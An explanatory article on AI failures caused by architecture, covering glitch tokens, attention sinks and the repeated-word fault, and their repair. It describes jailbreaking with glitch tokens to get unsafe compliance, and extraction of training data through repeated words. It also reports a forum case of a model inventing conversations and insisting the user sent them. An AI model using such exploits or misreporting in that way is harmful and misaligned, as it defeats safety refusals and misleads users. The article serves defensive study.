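# AI safety failures caused by model architecture rather than by training data or objectives

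## Data, objective and architecture as sources of failure

A large language model is a program that continues text one small piece at a time. Its behaviour depends on the text it learned from, what its developers rewarded during training, and its architecture, which is the design that stays fixed while training adjusts the numbers inside it. Some failures come largely from the architecture. For example, when a user asks some models to keep repeating a single word, they eventually stop and print unrelated text, sometimes including passages memorised from the training data. In *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models*, Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) traced this fault to the mechanism these models use to pick out the first word of their input.

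### From text to output

A separate program, the tokenizer, cuts a sentence such as "The water is lower" into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and replaces each token with its number in that vocabulary. The model receives these numbers, never the letters. Most tokenizers build the vocabulary by byte-pair encoding, an old compression method. *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (Sennrich, Haddow and Birch, 2015) adapted it so that a translation system with a limited vocabulary could handle words absent from its training text.

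The procedure starts from single characters. It counts every pair of neighbouring symbols in a body of text, merges the most frequent pair into a new symbol, and repeats this as many times as the designers choose. Sennrich and colleagues give a toy example with the words *low*, *lowest*, *newer* and *wider*. The procedure first joins *r* to the end-of-word marker, then *l* and *o* into *lo*, *lo* and *w* into *low*, and finally *e* and the word-final *r* into a word-final *er*. The word *lower* is not in the example, but the tokenizer can apply the merges to it in the same order and get two tokens, *low* and *er*.

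The method can add a fragment to the vocabulary as a step toward a longer word, after which the fragment never occurs on its own. In the training text of Sennrich and colleagues, for example, every *safeguar* had become part of *safeguard*. They found no such fragments when they tested their system, and they mentioned the issue in a footnote. In language models, these fragments can become glitch tokens, vocabulary entries that make a model behave as if it had read something else.

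Each token number then selects a row from a table of embeddings, the learned lists of numbers that represent tokens inside the model. The row for *low* contains no letters, so any ability to handle the word's spelling has to come from training. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer, the design that most current language models still follow. Each row in that transformer's table held 512 numbers.

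A stack of layers revises these vectors. The operation that lets information pass between tokens is attention, in which each token takes in a weighted average of information from itself and the tokens before it. Three learned matrices turn the vector at position i into a query qᵢ, a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ. The match between the query at position i and the key at position j then determines how much of value j flows into position i:

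aᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ / √d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ·kₘ / √d)

outputᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ vⱼ

Here d is the dimension of the query and key vectors. Both sums run from position 1 to position i because a mask blocks every later token. In the example sentence, the query from *lower* might match the key of *water*, adding information about what is lower to that position.

The first line is the softmax, which turns a list of scores into positive weights that sum to one. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Three scores of −5 become one third each, so the attention weights still sum to one even when a query matches nothing. The division by √d is meant to help training. Without it, the scores tend to grow with the vectors' dimension, d, and Vaswani and colleagues suspected that large scores push the softmax into a region where learning nearly stops.

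Attention by itself does not account for word order, so designers add a position signal. Most current models use rotary position encoding (RoPE), which rotates a token's vectors by an angle that grows with the token's position.

After attention comes a feed-forward layer, which processes each position separately. In the original design, it multiplies the vector by a learned matrix, sets negative results to zero and multiplies by a second matrix: FFN(x) = max(0, xW₁ + b₁)W₂ + b₂. The model adds the result to the feed-forward layer's input and passes the sum to the next layer. Vaswani and colleagues used stacks of six layers, and large models now have dozens.

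At the end, another learned matrix converts the last vector into a score for each vocabulary entry, and a second softmax turns the scores into probabilities. After "The water is lower", *than* and *today* might have high probabilities and *purple* a probability close to zero. A sampling program draws one token at random according to these probabilities, often after discarding the least likely candidates. It appends the token to the text, and the computation runs again for the next one.

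| Step | Designers fix | Training sets |
|---|---|---|
| Tokenizer | Vocabulary and merge rules | Nothing |
| Embeddings | Number of rows and their length | The numbers in each row |
| Attention | Softmax, scaling, mask, number of layers | Query, key, value and output matrices |
| Position encoding | Rotation angles | Usually nothing |
| Feed-forward layers | Width and type of function | Matrices W₁ and W₂, offsets b₁ and b₂ |
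| Output | Softmax over the vocabulary, sampling rule | The output matrix |

Designers also choose the number format, which limits the size and precision of every quantity in the calculation. Some parts of a model can be either fixed by designers or learned in training. Vaswani and colleagues marked position with fixed sine waves, tried learned position vectors instead, and got nearly identical results. The tokenizer is harder to classify because its merge rules come from counting text and so depend on data. It counts as architecture because the training that sets the weights cannot change it.

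### The three sources

*Introduction*, the opening chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, compares a model's weights to knobs. Each setting of the knobs gives a different program, and the programs they can produce form a family. The designers choose this family, and the learning algorithm then searches it for a program that performs well.

A failure in this process can come from the data, the objective or the architecture. The data is the text developers train the model on. The objective is the measure of success that training improves, such as the probability the model gives to the correct next token or the approval of human raters. The architecture determines the family, and therefore what the model can represent and compute. The chapter lists the search algorithm as a fourth component, but for tracing failures it can usually be grouped with the objective as part of the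 training procedure.

Failures caused by training and failures caused by architecture can both reach the user as wrong answers, so telling them apart takes some care. For example, a model that has learned "A is B" may be unable to produce A when a user asks about B. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory about language models, cites an analysis that attributes this to training, because an update that strengthens the step from A to B need not strengthen the step from B to A. Models also tend to neglect information in the middle of a long input. The survey attributes this to architecture, because the attention mask favours early tokens while relative position encodings weaken the influence of distant ones.

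Some architectural faults occur under every setting of the model's parameters. For example, softmax outputs sum to one whatever the model has learned. For other faults, a good setting exists but ordinary training does not find it. Better data or a better objective might then fix the problem, even though the architecture made it likely.

### Changing one component at a time

To test whether the architecture causes a failure, researchers can hold the data and objective fixed, change one component of the architecture, and see whether the failure disappears or moves. Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024) ran unusually well-controlled experiments of this kind in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*. They studied the attention sink, a token, usually the first, that receives a large share of attention regardless of its meaning. A sink is not a failure in itself, but the repeated-word fault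 arises from it.

Researchers trained small models, with about 60 million parameters excluding embeddings, on five billion tokens and changed one factor at a time. To track the attention sink, the tendency of the first token to draw a large share of attention, they measured the percentage of attention heads (the parallel attention operations within each layer) that gave the first token more than 30% of their attention on average. The figure was 18.18% with the standard setup. The sink persisted under all six position schemes tested, including one with no position encoding. Replacing the softmax with a sigmoid, which weights each token independently so that the weights need not sum to one, cut the figure to 0.44%.

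On its own, that result could be due to either the shape of the sigmoid or the missing sum-to-one rule. Gu and colleagues therefore restored the rule while keeping the sigmoid, and the figure rose to 30.24%. The models predicted text about equally well throughout. At one billion parameters, replacing softmax with a sigmoid without the rule lowered the figure from 45.11% to 2.46%. The low figures rely on a substitute measure, because weights without a fixed total must be rescaled before anyone can measure a share of attention. Despite this weakness, the evidence against the sum-to-one rule is strong.

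The training data also affects the attention sink. When the first two tokens of every training sequence were random, the sink mostly moved to the second position. When the model was trained on much less text, the sink vanished. When the objective no longer required the model to predict the first few tokens, the sink could appear on any of them. The softmax rule makes a sink likely, but a model develops one only with enough training, and the data and objective influence where it appears. Attributing a failure to architecture, data or objective is usually a matter of degree, and researchers dispute several of these attributions.

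Retraining a large model once for every suspect component takes a lot of compute, and methods that take less, such as comparing finished models, give weaker evidence. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) reports that the safest flagship models in its comparison all use a mixture of experts, a design in which a router sends each token to a few of many sub-networks. It also concludes that the effect of this design on safety "still remains unclear". Finished models also differ in their data, training and size, so ranking them by safety cannot isolate the effect of the routing.

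Another substitute is to keep a finished model's weights and change something around them. *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) did this in ten models by replacing each known glitch token with other tokens that spell the same text. This repaired 85.10% of the glitch tokens on average. The result is good evidence that the fault lies in particular vocabulary entries, since the models could handle the same text in other tokens. The result does not show how those entries became faulty. If a tokenizer creates an entry that the training text hardly ever uses, changing either the tokenizer or the training text could have prevented the fault.

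*Say Anything but This* (Ayoobi, Armstrong and Mukherjee, 2026) describes a harder case. The researchers put brackets around 5% of the content words in news articles and told open models from four families to replace only those words. In more than 11,000 trials, the models, including larger ones, sometimes produced the same word again from different tokens. For example, *unbelievable* went in as one token and came out as *un*, *bel* and *ievable*. Ayoobi and colleagues call these outputs phantom edits and attribute them to the tokenizer, which allows several token sequences for one string.

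Some phantom edits may be plain copying. In the one model examined closely, 72.2% of them swapped one single token for another, and the main pattern was a swap between a word with a leading space and the same word without one. Brackets can change whether a word has a leading space, so a model that merely copied the word could produce the same result. Blocking the offending tokens cut phantom edits to roughly 0–5%, but blocking the tokens behind a failure reduces that failure almost by definition. Most models also left fewer words unchanged afterwards, which is more telling. A full test would require retraining a model with a different tokenizer, which Ayoobi and colleagues ruled out because of the cost. They note that swapping the tokenizer without retraining would damage performance generally, because the weights have adapted to the old tokens.

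The same reasoning can separate the objective from the data. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents search for ways to train a two-billion-parameter model out of sycophancy, the habit of giving in to a user's stated opinion. In two searches, the agents could change the data but not the objective, which was plain imitation of example answers. Their best methods closed 4.5% and 6.0% of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score. Adding one term to the objective, to train the model towards the outputs of a frozen copy of itself, raised this to 18.7%, and a search without these restrictions reached 26.4%.

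For this failure, the objective mattered more than the data, though Chen and colleagues ran each search once, on a single model, and call the result a case study. The architecture does not necessarily account for the remaining gap of almost three quarters, because each method trained for about half an hour on one processor and a longer run might have closed more of the gap.

### Why the source matters for safety

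Developers usually respond to bad behaviour by training the model further on examples of what it should and should not do. This changes the weights but not the tokenizer, the softmax or the number format. Training can sometimes teach a model to work around a flaw in its design, but only if the examples trigger the flaw, and some flaws have no workaround.

Some evidence suggests that later training leaves such features mostly in place. Gu and colleagues compared base models with their instruction-trained chat versions. The share of attention heads with a sink went from 92.47% to 92.88% in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, from 99.02% to 98.85% in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, and from 97.49% to 88.34% in Mistral 7B. This training was not meant to remove sinks, so the comparison does not rule out removing them through training. However, developers rarely aim safety training at faults they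 have not noticed.

Such faults are easy to miss with ordinary test prompts. Tang and colleagues give the example of "fortawesome" and "fort awesome", which differ by one space. A model given the first, a glitch token, answered about a game of building forts, but it described the intended icon library when given the second. A tester writing normal sentences would include such a string only by luck. Benchmarks may miss these faults too. When Yona and colleagues patched the repeated-word fault in three models, scores on five standard benchmarks changed by less than two percentage points, so those scores could hardly have revealed the fault.

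This bears on safety cases, which developers use to argue that a system is fit for use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), following established safety engineering, defines a safety case as "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence", that a system is safe for a given application in a given operating environment. According to *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026), a safety case for an AI system aims to show that deploying or operating the system poses no unacceptable risk.

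## Glitch tokens: vocabulary entries the model did not learn properly

Early in 2023, when a user asked ChatGPT to repeat the string " SolidGoldMagikarp", it answered "distribute". Rumbelow and Watkins (2023) reported this and many similar failures in *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*. They found the failures by accident while sorting the token embeddings of GPT models into clusters. They looked up the token nearest the centre of each cluster, expecting a word typical of the group, but the same few odd strings kept turning up, including " TheNitromeFan", "cloneembedreportprint" and " SolidGoldMagikarp", whose leading space is part of the token. Many of these strings had embeddings close to the average for the whole vocabulary.

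ChatGPT turned " TheNitromeFan" into "182" and stalled on most of the other strings. A version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions evaded the request ("I can't hear you"), produced an unrelated word, or insulted the user ("You're a jerk"). Some of its answers changed between runs even at temperature zero, where the sampling program always picks the most probable token and the output should not vary. Rumbelow and Watkins guessed that several tokens had almost equal scores in these cases, so tiny rounding errors determined which one was picked.

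They then asked ChatGPT to repeat each of the 50,257 tokens. After a second round of tests, 374 remained that it had trouble repeating. They called about 133 of these "truly weird" and the other 241 "merely confused". The confused ones were often pieces of familiar words. For example, ChatGPT returned "bsite" as "website" and "ysics" as "physics". Later estimates of how common glitch tokens are depend heavily on whether such pieces count.

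### How an entry misses its training

Rumbelow and Watkins offered a partial explanation that later work has largely confirmed. Developers build the tokenizer from one collection of text and train the model on another, which they usually filter more carefully. Byte-pair encoding gives a string its own vocabulary entry if the string occurs often enough in the tokenizer's text. Many of the strange strings seemed to come from online shops, Reddit threads and the log files of computer games. If the developers then leave those pages out of the model's training text, the entries remain in the vocabulary but almost never appear in training.

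The effect on the embedding follows from the way training adjusts the table. In a common form of training, each step changes a row e of the input table by the rule

e ← (1 − ηλ)e − ηg

Here g is the gradient, the direction of change to the row that would most increase the model's error, and η is the learning rate, which sets the step size. The factor λ sets the strength of weight decay, a slight shrinking that keeps weights small. If the token does not occur in the text for that step, g is zero and only the shrinking remains. After n such steps, the row equals its random starting values multiplied by (1 − ηλ)ⁿ. With η = 0.0003 and λ = 0.1, for example, 100,000 steps leave about 5% of the starting values. Without weight decay, the row keeps its starting values.

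In both cases the row holds random numbers that carry no information about the string. The layers above have learned to process the rows of ordinary tokens, but not this row.

Byte-pair encoding can also produce such entries from its intermediate steps, as the footnote by Sennrich and colleagues anticipated. For instance, the token " TheNitrome" is left over from building " TheNitromeFan". Sometimes a single document is enough to create junk tokens. In *Fishing for Magikarp*, Land and Bartolo (2024) used the published tokenizer data of StarCoder2, a family of models for programming, to trace several long junk tokens to one file that repeated mock-Latin filler text to demonstrate the maximum length of Java variable names.

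### Finding under-trained tokens in the weights

Tokens the model did not learn properly have distinctive entries in the embedding table, so researchers can look for them without prompting the model. Land and Bartolo built an automatic method on this idea. It first uses the tokenizer to convert each token to text and back, and sets aside any that do not return as the same token, since ordinary text can never produce them. It also sets aside tokens that contain only part of a character's code.

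Next, the program scores the remaining tokens. For the many models that use separate tables for reading and predicting tokens, the score is the length of the token's row in the input table, ‖E_in,i‖. Weight decay drives this length towards zero if the token never appears in training.

Other models use a single table for both purposes, and there the length is a poor guide. Every training step changes every row used for prediction, because the model has to lower the scores of all the tokens that do not come next. Tokens that are never the right answer therefore drift in a shared direction. Land and Bartolo estimated this direction by averaging the rows of a set t_ref of entries known to be unused, such as placeholders:

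u_ref = (1 / |t_ref|) Σ E_out,i, summed over i in t_ref

They then measured how far each row points away from it:

Cᵢ = 1 − (E_out,i · u_ref) / (‖E_out,i‖ ‖u_ref‖)

A value near zero means that the row points the same way as the unused entries, which makes the token a suspect.

The scores rank tokens but don't give a cut-off, so the last step is to test the model directly. Land and Bartolo took the most suspicious 2% of tokens and tested each with repetitive prompts that would make a normal token very likely to come next. They confirmed a token as under-trained if its probability stayed below 1% in every prompt.

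The developers of OLMo, an open model, publish their training data, so Land and Bartolo could compare the scores with actual token counts. The scores closely matched the counts for both common and rare tokens. Land and Bartolo also ran the prompt test on 49,575 OLMo tokens and confirmed 191 as glitch tokens. The shortlist, which was the top 2% of tokens, included 175 of these and missed 16.

All the models Land and Bartolo tested had under-trained tokens, typically between 0.1% and 1% of the vocabulary. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, they confirmed 556 of the 2,540 candidate tokens as under-trained. OpenAI's models before GPT-4o also failed on many tokens that they had identified in open models with the same tokenizer.

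*Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models* (2024) describes a later detection method that searches for clusters of glitch tokens in the embedding table and needed 73.40% fewer queries than testing every token. It found only 63.20% of the glitch tokens on average, so a scan that finds none is weak evidence that the vocabulary has none.

### Why newer counts are so much higher

In October 2026, Tang and colleagues tested every vocabulary entry in ten open models as part of their work on GlitchPatch. They asked each model to repeat the entry's text exactly, spell it character by character, and count its characters. They counted an entry as a glitch token if the model failed any of these tests. By this standard, Llama-3.1-8B had 22,026 glitch tokens among its 128,256 entries, or 17.17%. Across the ten models, the share ranged from 11.86% in Qwen3.8-27B, a 2026 model from Alibaba, to 19.50% in Mistral-7B.

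The Llama figure is about forty times the number Land and Bartolo confirmed in the closely related Llama 3, mainly because the definition includes failures at spelling and counting characters. A model receives tokens rather than individual letters, so it can process a word's meaning correctly and still misspell it or miscount its characters. Of the 22,026 entries, 5,447 failed only on counting, and another 4,846 passed the repetition test but failed on spelling.

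That still leaves 11,733 entries that Llama-3.1-8B could not repeat, some twenty times the older count. The 2% shortlist is unlikely to explain the difference, since it missed so few tokens in OLMo. The pass mark probably matters more. Land and Bartolo counted a token only when the model gave it a probability below 1% even in prompts that made repetition easy, and they acknowledged that this strict threshold would miss some troublesome tokens. Tang and colleagues counted a token whenever the model's answer was not an exact match, so "bsite" counts if the model corrects it to "website", even if the model was trained on plenty of text about websites.

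Most of the 22,026 entries are therefore better described as tokens the model handles imperfectly than as tokens it never learned. Model size also matters. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 has the same vocabulary but failed on only 15,878 entries.

Most flagged tokens do not affect ordinary work very often. Across four standard benchmarks, 1.9% of questions contained a flagged token. Tang and colleagues had a replacement for the token in 489 cases, and using it changed whether the answer was correct in seven of them. The effect is much larger when a task depends on the token itself. Tang and colleagues sampled 2,000 flagged tokens for each of five models and asked the models to answer a question about something whose name contained the token, copy a sentence that included it, and complete code that used it as an identifier. The models failed at least one of these tasks for 70.7%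 of the tokens.

### Repairing a token by splitting it differently

Tang and colleagues tried to repair glitch tokens by deleting the tokenizer merge rules that create them, so that the text reaches the model as smaller pieces. This increased the share of faulty vocabulary entries in both models they tested. In Llama-3.1-8B, it repaired about 8,100 glitch tokens but broke about 10,300 normal ones, raising the share from 17.17% to 18.91%. In Qwen3.8-27B, the share rose from 11.86% to 12.74%.

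The damage occurs because tokens share merge rules. In Qwen3.8-27B, "rastructure" is a glitch token, but the tokenizer also uses it to build "Infrastructure", which the model handles normally. Without the rule for "rastructure", the tokenizer splits "Infrastructure" into three tokens, and the model fails the tests on that word. Deleting more rules broke more normal tokens in both models.

GlitchPatch avoids this damage because it doesn't change the tokenizer and replaces only the glitch tokens in the tokenizer's output. For each glitch token, the program searches in advance for the best other token sequence that spells the same text and stores it in a table. Normal tokens pass through unchanged, so "Infrastructure" stays whole even when "rastructure" on its own is replaced.

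The glitch token "fortawesome" led a model to describe a fort-building game instead of an icon library. To replace it, the program searches for chains of normal tokens that spell the whole string. Depending on the vocabulary, one chain might be *fort* and *awesome*, and another *for*, *ta*, *we* and *some*. Neither inserts a space, so the user's text stays the same, but the model now receives embeddings it has learned to use.

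To choose between chains, the program tries the most promising ones on 12 prompts about repeating, spelling and counting. It gives each chain p for a glitch token g the score

U(g, p) = N_fix/m − κ N_reg/m₊ − λΔ/B

where m is the number of prompts, N_fix is the number that failed with the original token and now pass, and N_reg is the number that used to pass and now fail. The number that passed originally is m₊, and Δ is the number of tokens added, up to a limit B of 8. Tang and colleagues set κ to 2, so that breaking a prompt costs more than fixing one gains, and λ (here a small penalty for length) to 0.02.

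Suppose "fortawesome" passes 4 of the 12 prompts as a single token, and replacing it with the chain *fort* and *awesome* fixes 7 of the other 8 without breaking any. The score is 7/12 − 0 − 0.02 × 1/8, or about 0.58. If the chain broke one of the four prompts that used to pass, the score would drop by 2 × 1/4 to about 0.08, barely above the minimum of 0.05. A chain must also pass separate checks before the program stores it.

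Earlier repairs work inside the model. *GlitchProber* (2024) describes a method that corrects the model's activations, the intermediate values it computes while running. *One Bad Token Spoils the Barrel* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) introduces GlitchEdit, which changes the faulty token's embedding. *GlitchCleaner* (Fan, Li and Li, 2026) proposes adding a small trained module that switches on when a glitch token appears. The GlitchPatch team compared their method with these three on the same ten models.

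| Repair | What it changes | Average share of glitch tokens fixed |
|---|---|---|
| GlitchProber | Activations, each time the model runs | 24.63% |
| GlitchEdit | The token's embedding | 58.39% |
| GlitchCleaner | An added branch of the network | 70.73% |
| GlitchPatch | The token numbers sent to the model | 85.10% |

For GlitchPatch, the share ranged from 80.50% to 91.04%. No normal token got worse on any model, because normal tokens never match an entry in the table. A replacement could still disturb the words around it, so Tang and colleagues asked three models questions about neighbouring words. Accuracy changed by at most 0.2 percentage points.

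The comparison somewhat favours GlitchPatch, because it chooses replacements using the same three skills that the final test measures, though with different prompts. The tasks on names, copying and code give a fairer comparison. GlitchPatch raised average accuracy on them from 45.2% to 67.8%, while GlitchCleaner, the next best method, reached 57.9%. GlitchPatch also made the 32 tokens after the replaced one 3.8% more predictable by the usual measure of error, so the replacement pieces gave the model information about the string that the single token had not.

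This repair does not work for tokens that have no equivalent tokenization. In Qwen3.8-27B, these were single bytes and other short units, and they made up 5% of glitch tokens. The table also applies to only one set of weights, so developers have to rebuild it after further training. Rebuilding the table took between 0.36 and 2.08 hours for the models in the study.

### From wrong output to unsafe output

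A model that misreads a product name because of a glitch token gives a wrong answer. The danger is greater if a glitch token can also lead a model to comply with a harmful request it would otherwise refuse. Safety training may not prevent this, since the token's input embedding receives no gradient if none of the safety examples contain the token.

In *One Bad Token Spoils the Barrel*, Tang and colleagues reported that deliberately using glitch tokens produced unsafe output at an average rate of 96.36%. Editing the embeddings with GlitchEdit reduced the rate to 2.87%, a drop large enough to suggest that the embeddings caused most of the effect. The team also found that some tokens worked across model families and against moderation systems, and it disclosed its findings to nine providers, including OpenAI and Anthropic.

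The GlitchPatch experiments give a lower estimate under less selective conditions. For each of three models, Tang and colleagues placed randomly chosen glitch tokens in 1,000 harmful requests. On average, the models gave unsafe responses to 23.4% of these requests, according to a judge model that agreed with human raters in 93% of a sample. When GlitchPatch split the same text into different tokens, the figure fell to 6.1%.

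Because the wording was identical in both conditions, the tokenization must account for the difference. However, the team did not test the requests without any inserted string, so the figures do not show how much a glitch token raises the risk above that of a plain request. Splitting ordinary words in the same requests would also help show whether unusual splitting affects refusals by itself. Both experiments began with harmful requests, so they provide little evidence about accidental harm. An ordinary user is more likely to get a wrong answer, for example when an AI agent reads a database field that contains a glitch token.

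Separate safety filters do not necessarily close the gap, because a filter and a model may split the same text differently.

### Reports about recent frontier models

Tang and colleagues state that the problem persists in GPT-5, GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5. The evidence is strongest for GPT-5. In *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data*, Finke (2025) asked GPT-5 to repeat an Abkhaz word for "population", and it replied with a Malayalam word that apparently means "people". Finke could look for such tokens because OpenAI had released the weights of a related model, gpt-oss. OpenAI's documentation for that model, *gpt-oss*, describes its tokenizer as an extension of GPT-4o's.

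In gpt-oss, about 936 tokens had very short embedding rows, as Land and Bartolo's account predicts for entries that never appeared in training. But some odd strings in Abkhaz, Thai and other languages had unusually long rows, and Finke could not fully explain why. GPT-5's wrong answer may help explain this. "People" is close in meaning to "population", so the model may have learned roughly what the token means without learning how to write it. A search for short rows alone would miss such a token.

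The source cited for GPT-6 is a bug report on OpenAI's developer forum titled "infinite token repetition loop". Models can fall into loops for many reasons, and the title does not identify a faulty vocabulary entry.

*Opus 5 Glitch Text*, a forum post from July 2026, describes a short phrase that refers to text the user has not supplied. Given this phrase, Claude Opus 5 sometimes wrote the missing text itself, including invented conversations, and then maintained that the user had sent it. One commenter got this result about 70% of the time. Another failed in more than 30 attempts on Anthropic's website but succeeded through the company's API.

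The post's author suggests that the model treats the phrase as an unfinished document and continues it. This fits the finding that variants of the phrase, such as one asking about a mathematical proof, produced a matching kind of text. The type of dash in the phrase also seemed to matter, so tokenization may play some part, but nobody in the discussion traced the behaviour to a single token. It looks more like confusion about who is speaking than the effect of a glitch token.

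The case for current models rests more securely on open ones, such as Qwen3.8-27B, in which researchers can test the whole vocabulary.

### Is this a data problem?

One could object that glitch tokens are a data problem more than an architectural one, since a model trained on text that better matched its vocabulary would have learned these entries.

Land and Bartolo's figures partly support this. The GPT-NeoX tokenizer and the GPT-NeoX 20B model were trained on the same dataset, and only 10 of the model's 993 candidate tokens proved to be under-trained. OLMo uses the same tokenizer with different training text, and 178 of its 993 candidates proved to be under-trained. GPT-J, which inherited its tokenizer from GPT-2, had 200 confirmed tokens, compared with 67 in the largest GPT-2. The models in these pairs differ in other ways, so the comparisons are not controlled experiments. Still, a vocabulary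 that causes almost no trouble with one body of training text can clearly cause much more with another.

The figures are also evidence against blaming the data alone. OLMo's training text was not defective in itself, and a tokenizer built from that text would probably have produced far fewer undertrained entries.

A contrasting case is words that appear too often in a model's training data. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (Miyashita, 2026) studied the output matrix, which scores the candidate tokens. It used singular value decomposition to break the matrix into separate directions ranked by strength, then listed the tokens that each direction favours most. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, several strong directions favoured vocabulary that Miyashita judged ethically inappropriate to print. These directions were present both before and after the model was trained to be an assistant. In Gemma-2-2B, a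 leading direction favoured English spellings from before the nineteenth century.

Miyashita attributes these patterns to over-representation in the training text, whereas glitch tokens come from under-representation. He inferred this from the weights, without counts from the text itself, and did not test whether the model produces the offensive words more often. If he is right, this is a data problem, because a new tokenizer would split the words differently but they would still be over-represented in the training text.

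The same decomposition gives a score for glitch tokens. With S_k as the strength of direction k and U_vk as the part that token v plays in it, the score is

WPS(v) = Σₖ S_k |U_vk|

A low value means the token contributes little to any strong direction. Miyashita flagged tokens more than two standard deviations below the average, which came to 3.87% of the vocabulary in Qwen2.5-1.5B. He has not yet checked the list against known glitch tokens, and some of the flagged tokens may just be rare.

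Training the tokenizer and the model on the same dataset does not remove every glitch token. GPT-NeoX was trained this way, but the fragment "FFIRMED", a leftover like " TheNitrome", was still under-trained. Miyashita cites an estimate that such leftovers make up about 10% of the tokens in major tokenizers. More text of the same sort would not help much, because the tokenizer would keep merging the fragment into the longer token before the model could learn from it.

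Developers could instead use BPE-dropout, which skips some merges at random during training so that the model also trains on the fragments those merges would have joined. Land and Bartolo mention this as a possible remedy but note that nobody had compared it directly with the usual method on state-of-the-art models.

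## Repeated words and attention sinks

The repeated-word failure affects common words that the model has learned well, whereas glitch tokens fail because the model learned too little about them. Yona and colleagues gave Pythia-12B, an open model with public training data, a run of the word *as*. The model dropped the word and produced an explanation of 3D printing that loosely paraphrased a web page from its training data. Nasr and colleagues, who first described the failure in 2023, found that it could make ChatGPT output memorised training text, even though the model had been trained on human feedback.

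A paraphrase of a standard explanation is weak evidence of memorisation, and Yona and colleagues say it remains unclear how repetition leads to leaked data. They explain in more detail why the model stops repeating, starting with the attention sink.

### Why attention gathers on the first token

Softmax weights must sum to one, so an attention head has to put its weight somewhere even when no token holds information it can use. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, examined a head in Google's Gemma 7B. The head attends sharply to the previous token if that token is an apostrophe, and otherwise attends to the start token, a special marker that many models place before every input.

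In this example, the start token had the shortest value vector and the apostrophe had the longest. Attention to the start token therefore adds almost nothing to the head's output, so the head does almost nothing until an apostrophe appears. Such idle heads are common. In a typical prompt to the largest Llama 3.1 model (405 billion parameters), almost 80% of all attention went to the start token.

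The sink token usually also has an abnormal vector, in which a few entries, called massive activations, grow far larger than the rest. Gu and colleagues worked out how these entries attract attention in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. Before each attention step, the model rescales every vector to a standard size. If a vector has a few enormous entries, rescaling keeps those large and shrinks the others towards zero. The key computed from this vector points in an unusual direction that closely matches the queries of other tokens. The key is short, but the small angle between key and query still produces a high score.

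### How a repeated word comes to look like a first token

Yona and colleagues traced how the sink forms in LLaMA 2. In the first attention layer, a token's query and its own key are nearly at right angles, so each token attends mainly to other tokens. The first token can attend only to itself, because nothing comes before it and the mask blocks everything after it. Its output is therefore just its own value vector.

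This difference marks the first token. After the first attention layer, the vectors of first tokens and later tokens fall into two separate regions, and Yona and colleagues found a single neuron, one unit of a feed-forward layer, whose activation perfectly separated the two groups. In the next layer, a few other neurons respond to this difference by adding very large values to the first token's vector. Later layers then attend heavily to that token.

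A long run of one word makes the model treat a late repeat as if it were the beginning of the text. Identical tokens have identical value vectors, so averaging them gives the same vector. The first attention layer therefore gives the last *poem* in a long run of *poem* almost the same output as a *poem* standing alone. The neurons that enlarge the first token's vector then enlarge this one too.

Yona and colleagues also proved a theorem about inputs that consist of a fixed prefix followed by n copies of a token x. As n grows without limit, the model's final vector for the last copy converges to the vector it would compute for x alone. The theorem assumes that the position encoding is bounded and acts only on queries and keys, which is true of RoPE. It also assumes that the differences between attention scores are bounded and that the layers are Lipschitz continuous, meaning that the change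 in a layer's output is at most a constant multiple of the change in its input.

The argument is short for one layer. Let v be the value vector of x, and let aⱼ be the weight that the last copy gives to prefix token j, with value vector vⱼ. The copies share the remaining weight, so the attention output is

Σⱼ aⱼ vⱼ + (1 − Σⱼ aⱼ ) v

with both sums running over the k prefix tokens. For x alone, the output is v. The difference between the two is Σⱼ aⱼ (vⱼ − v), and its length is at most

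2rk e^δ / n

where r is the length of the longest value vector and δ reflects the largest possible gap between scores. The bound shrinks to zero as n grows. The continuity of the layers extends the result to any finite number of them.

If all tokens have equal attention scores, a 10-token prefix followed by 500 repeats receives 10/510 of the attention weight, or about 2%. The user's instruction is in that prefix, so it has almost no influence on this output. If the theorem's limit is a good guide, the model then continues as if a new document had just begun with the word *poem*, which would fit the unrelated text that follows.

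Real scores are not equal, and the gap strongly affects how quickly the prefix loses weight. Suppose a head favours different tokens, as in LLaMA 2, and scores each prefix token 3 points above each copy. Each prefix token then has e³, or about 20, times the weight of a copy. The prefix keeps about 29% of the weight after 500 repeats, and its share falls to 2% only after nearly 10,000. The theorem guarantees convergence in the limit, but not within the input length a model accepts.

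Yona and colleagues therefore put the start token and a short prefix before repeats of *cat*, *dog*, *the* or *bla*, and compared the output of LLaMA 2's first attention layer with its output for the same word alone. By 500 repeats, the two outputs had become clearly more similar.

A later paper, *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* (Kiya, Ohashi and colleagues, 2026), supports the idea that unmixed values create the mark. The researchers forced the sixteenth token of ordinary text to attend only to itself. In Llama 2, the share of heads with a sink at that position rose from 0.7% to 84.0%. The share also rose in the other four models, though only from 3.7% to 15.1% in Mistral 7B. Changing the position code on the first token's key did not substantially reduce the sink in any of the five models.

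Kiya and colleagues then used inputs of 64 identical tokens with no start token. In the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, massive activations appeared at every position. When they replaced one of the first three tokens with a different one, the massive activations no longer appeared after that token. The pattern was consistent in three of the five models and weaker in Mistral 7B and Pythia-1B. If all attention scores were equal, the different token would receive less than 2% of the attention weight by the end of the input. Either it receives much more than an equal share, or a small share is enough to stop the massive activations. Both possibilities would help explain why the failure often takes hundreds of repeats.

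### Switching off the neurons

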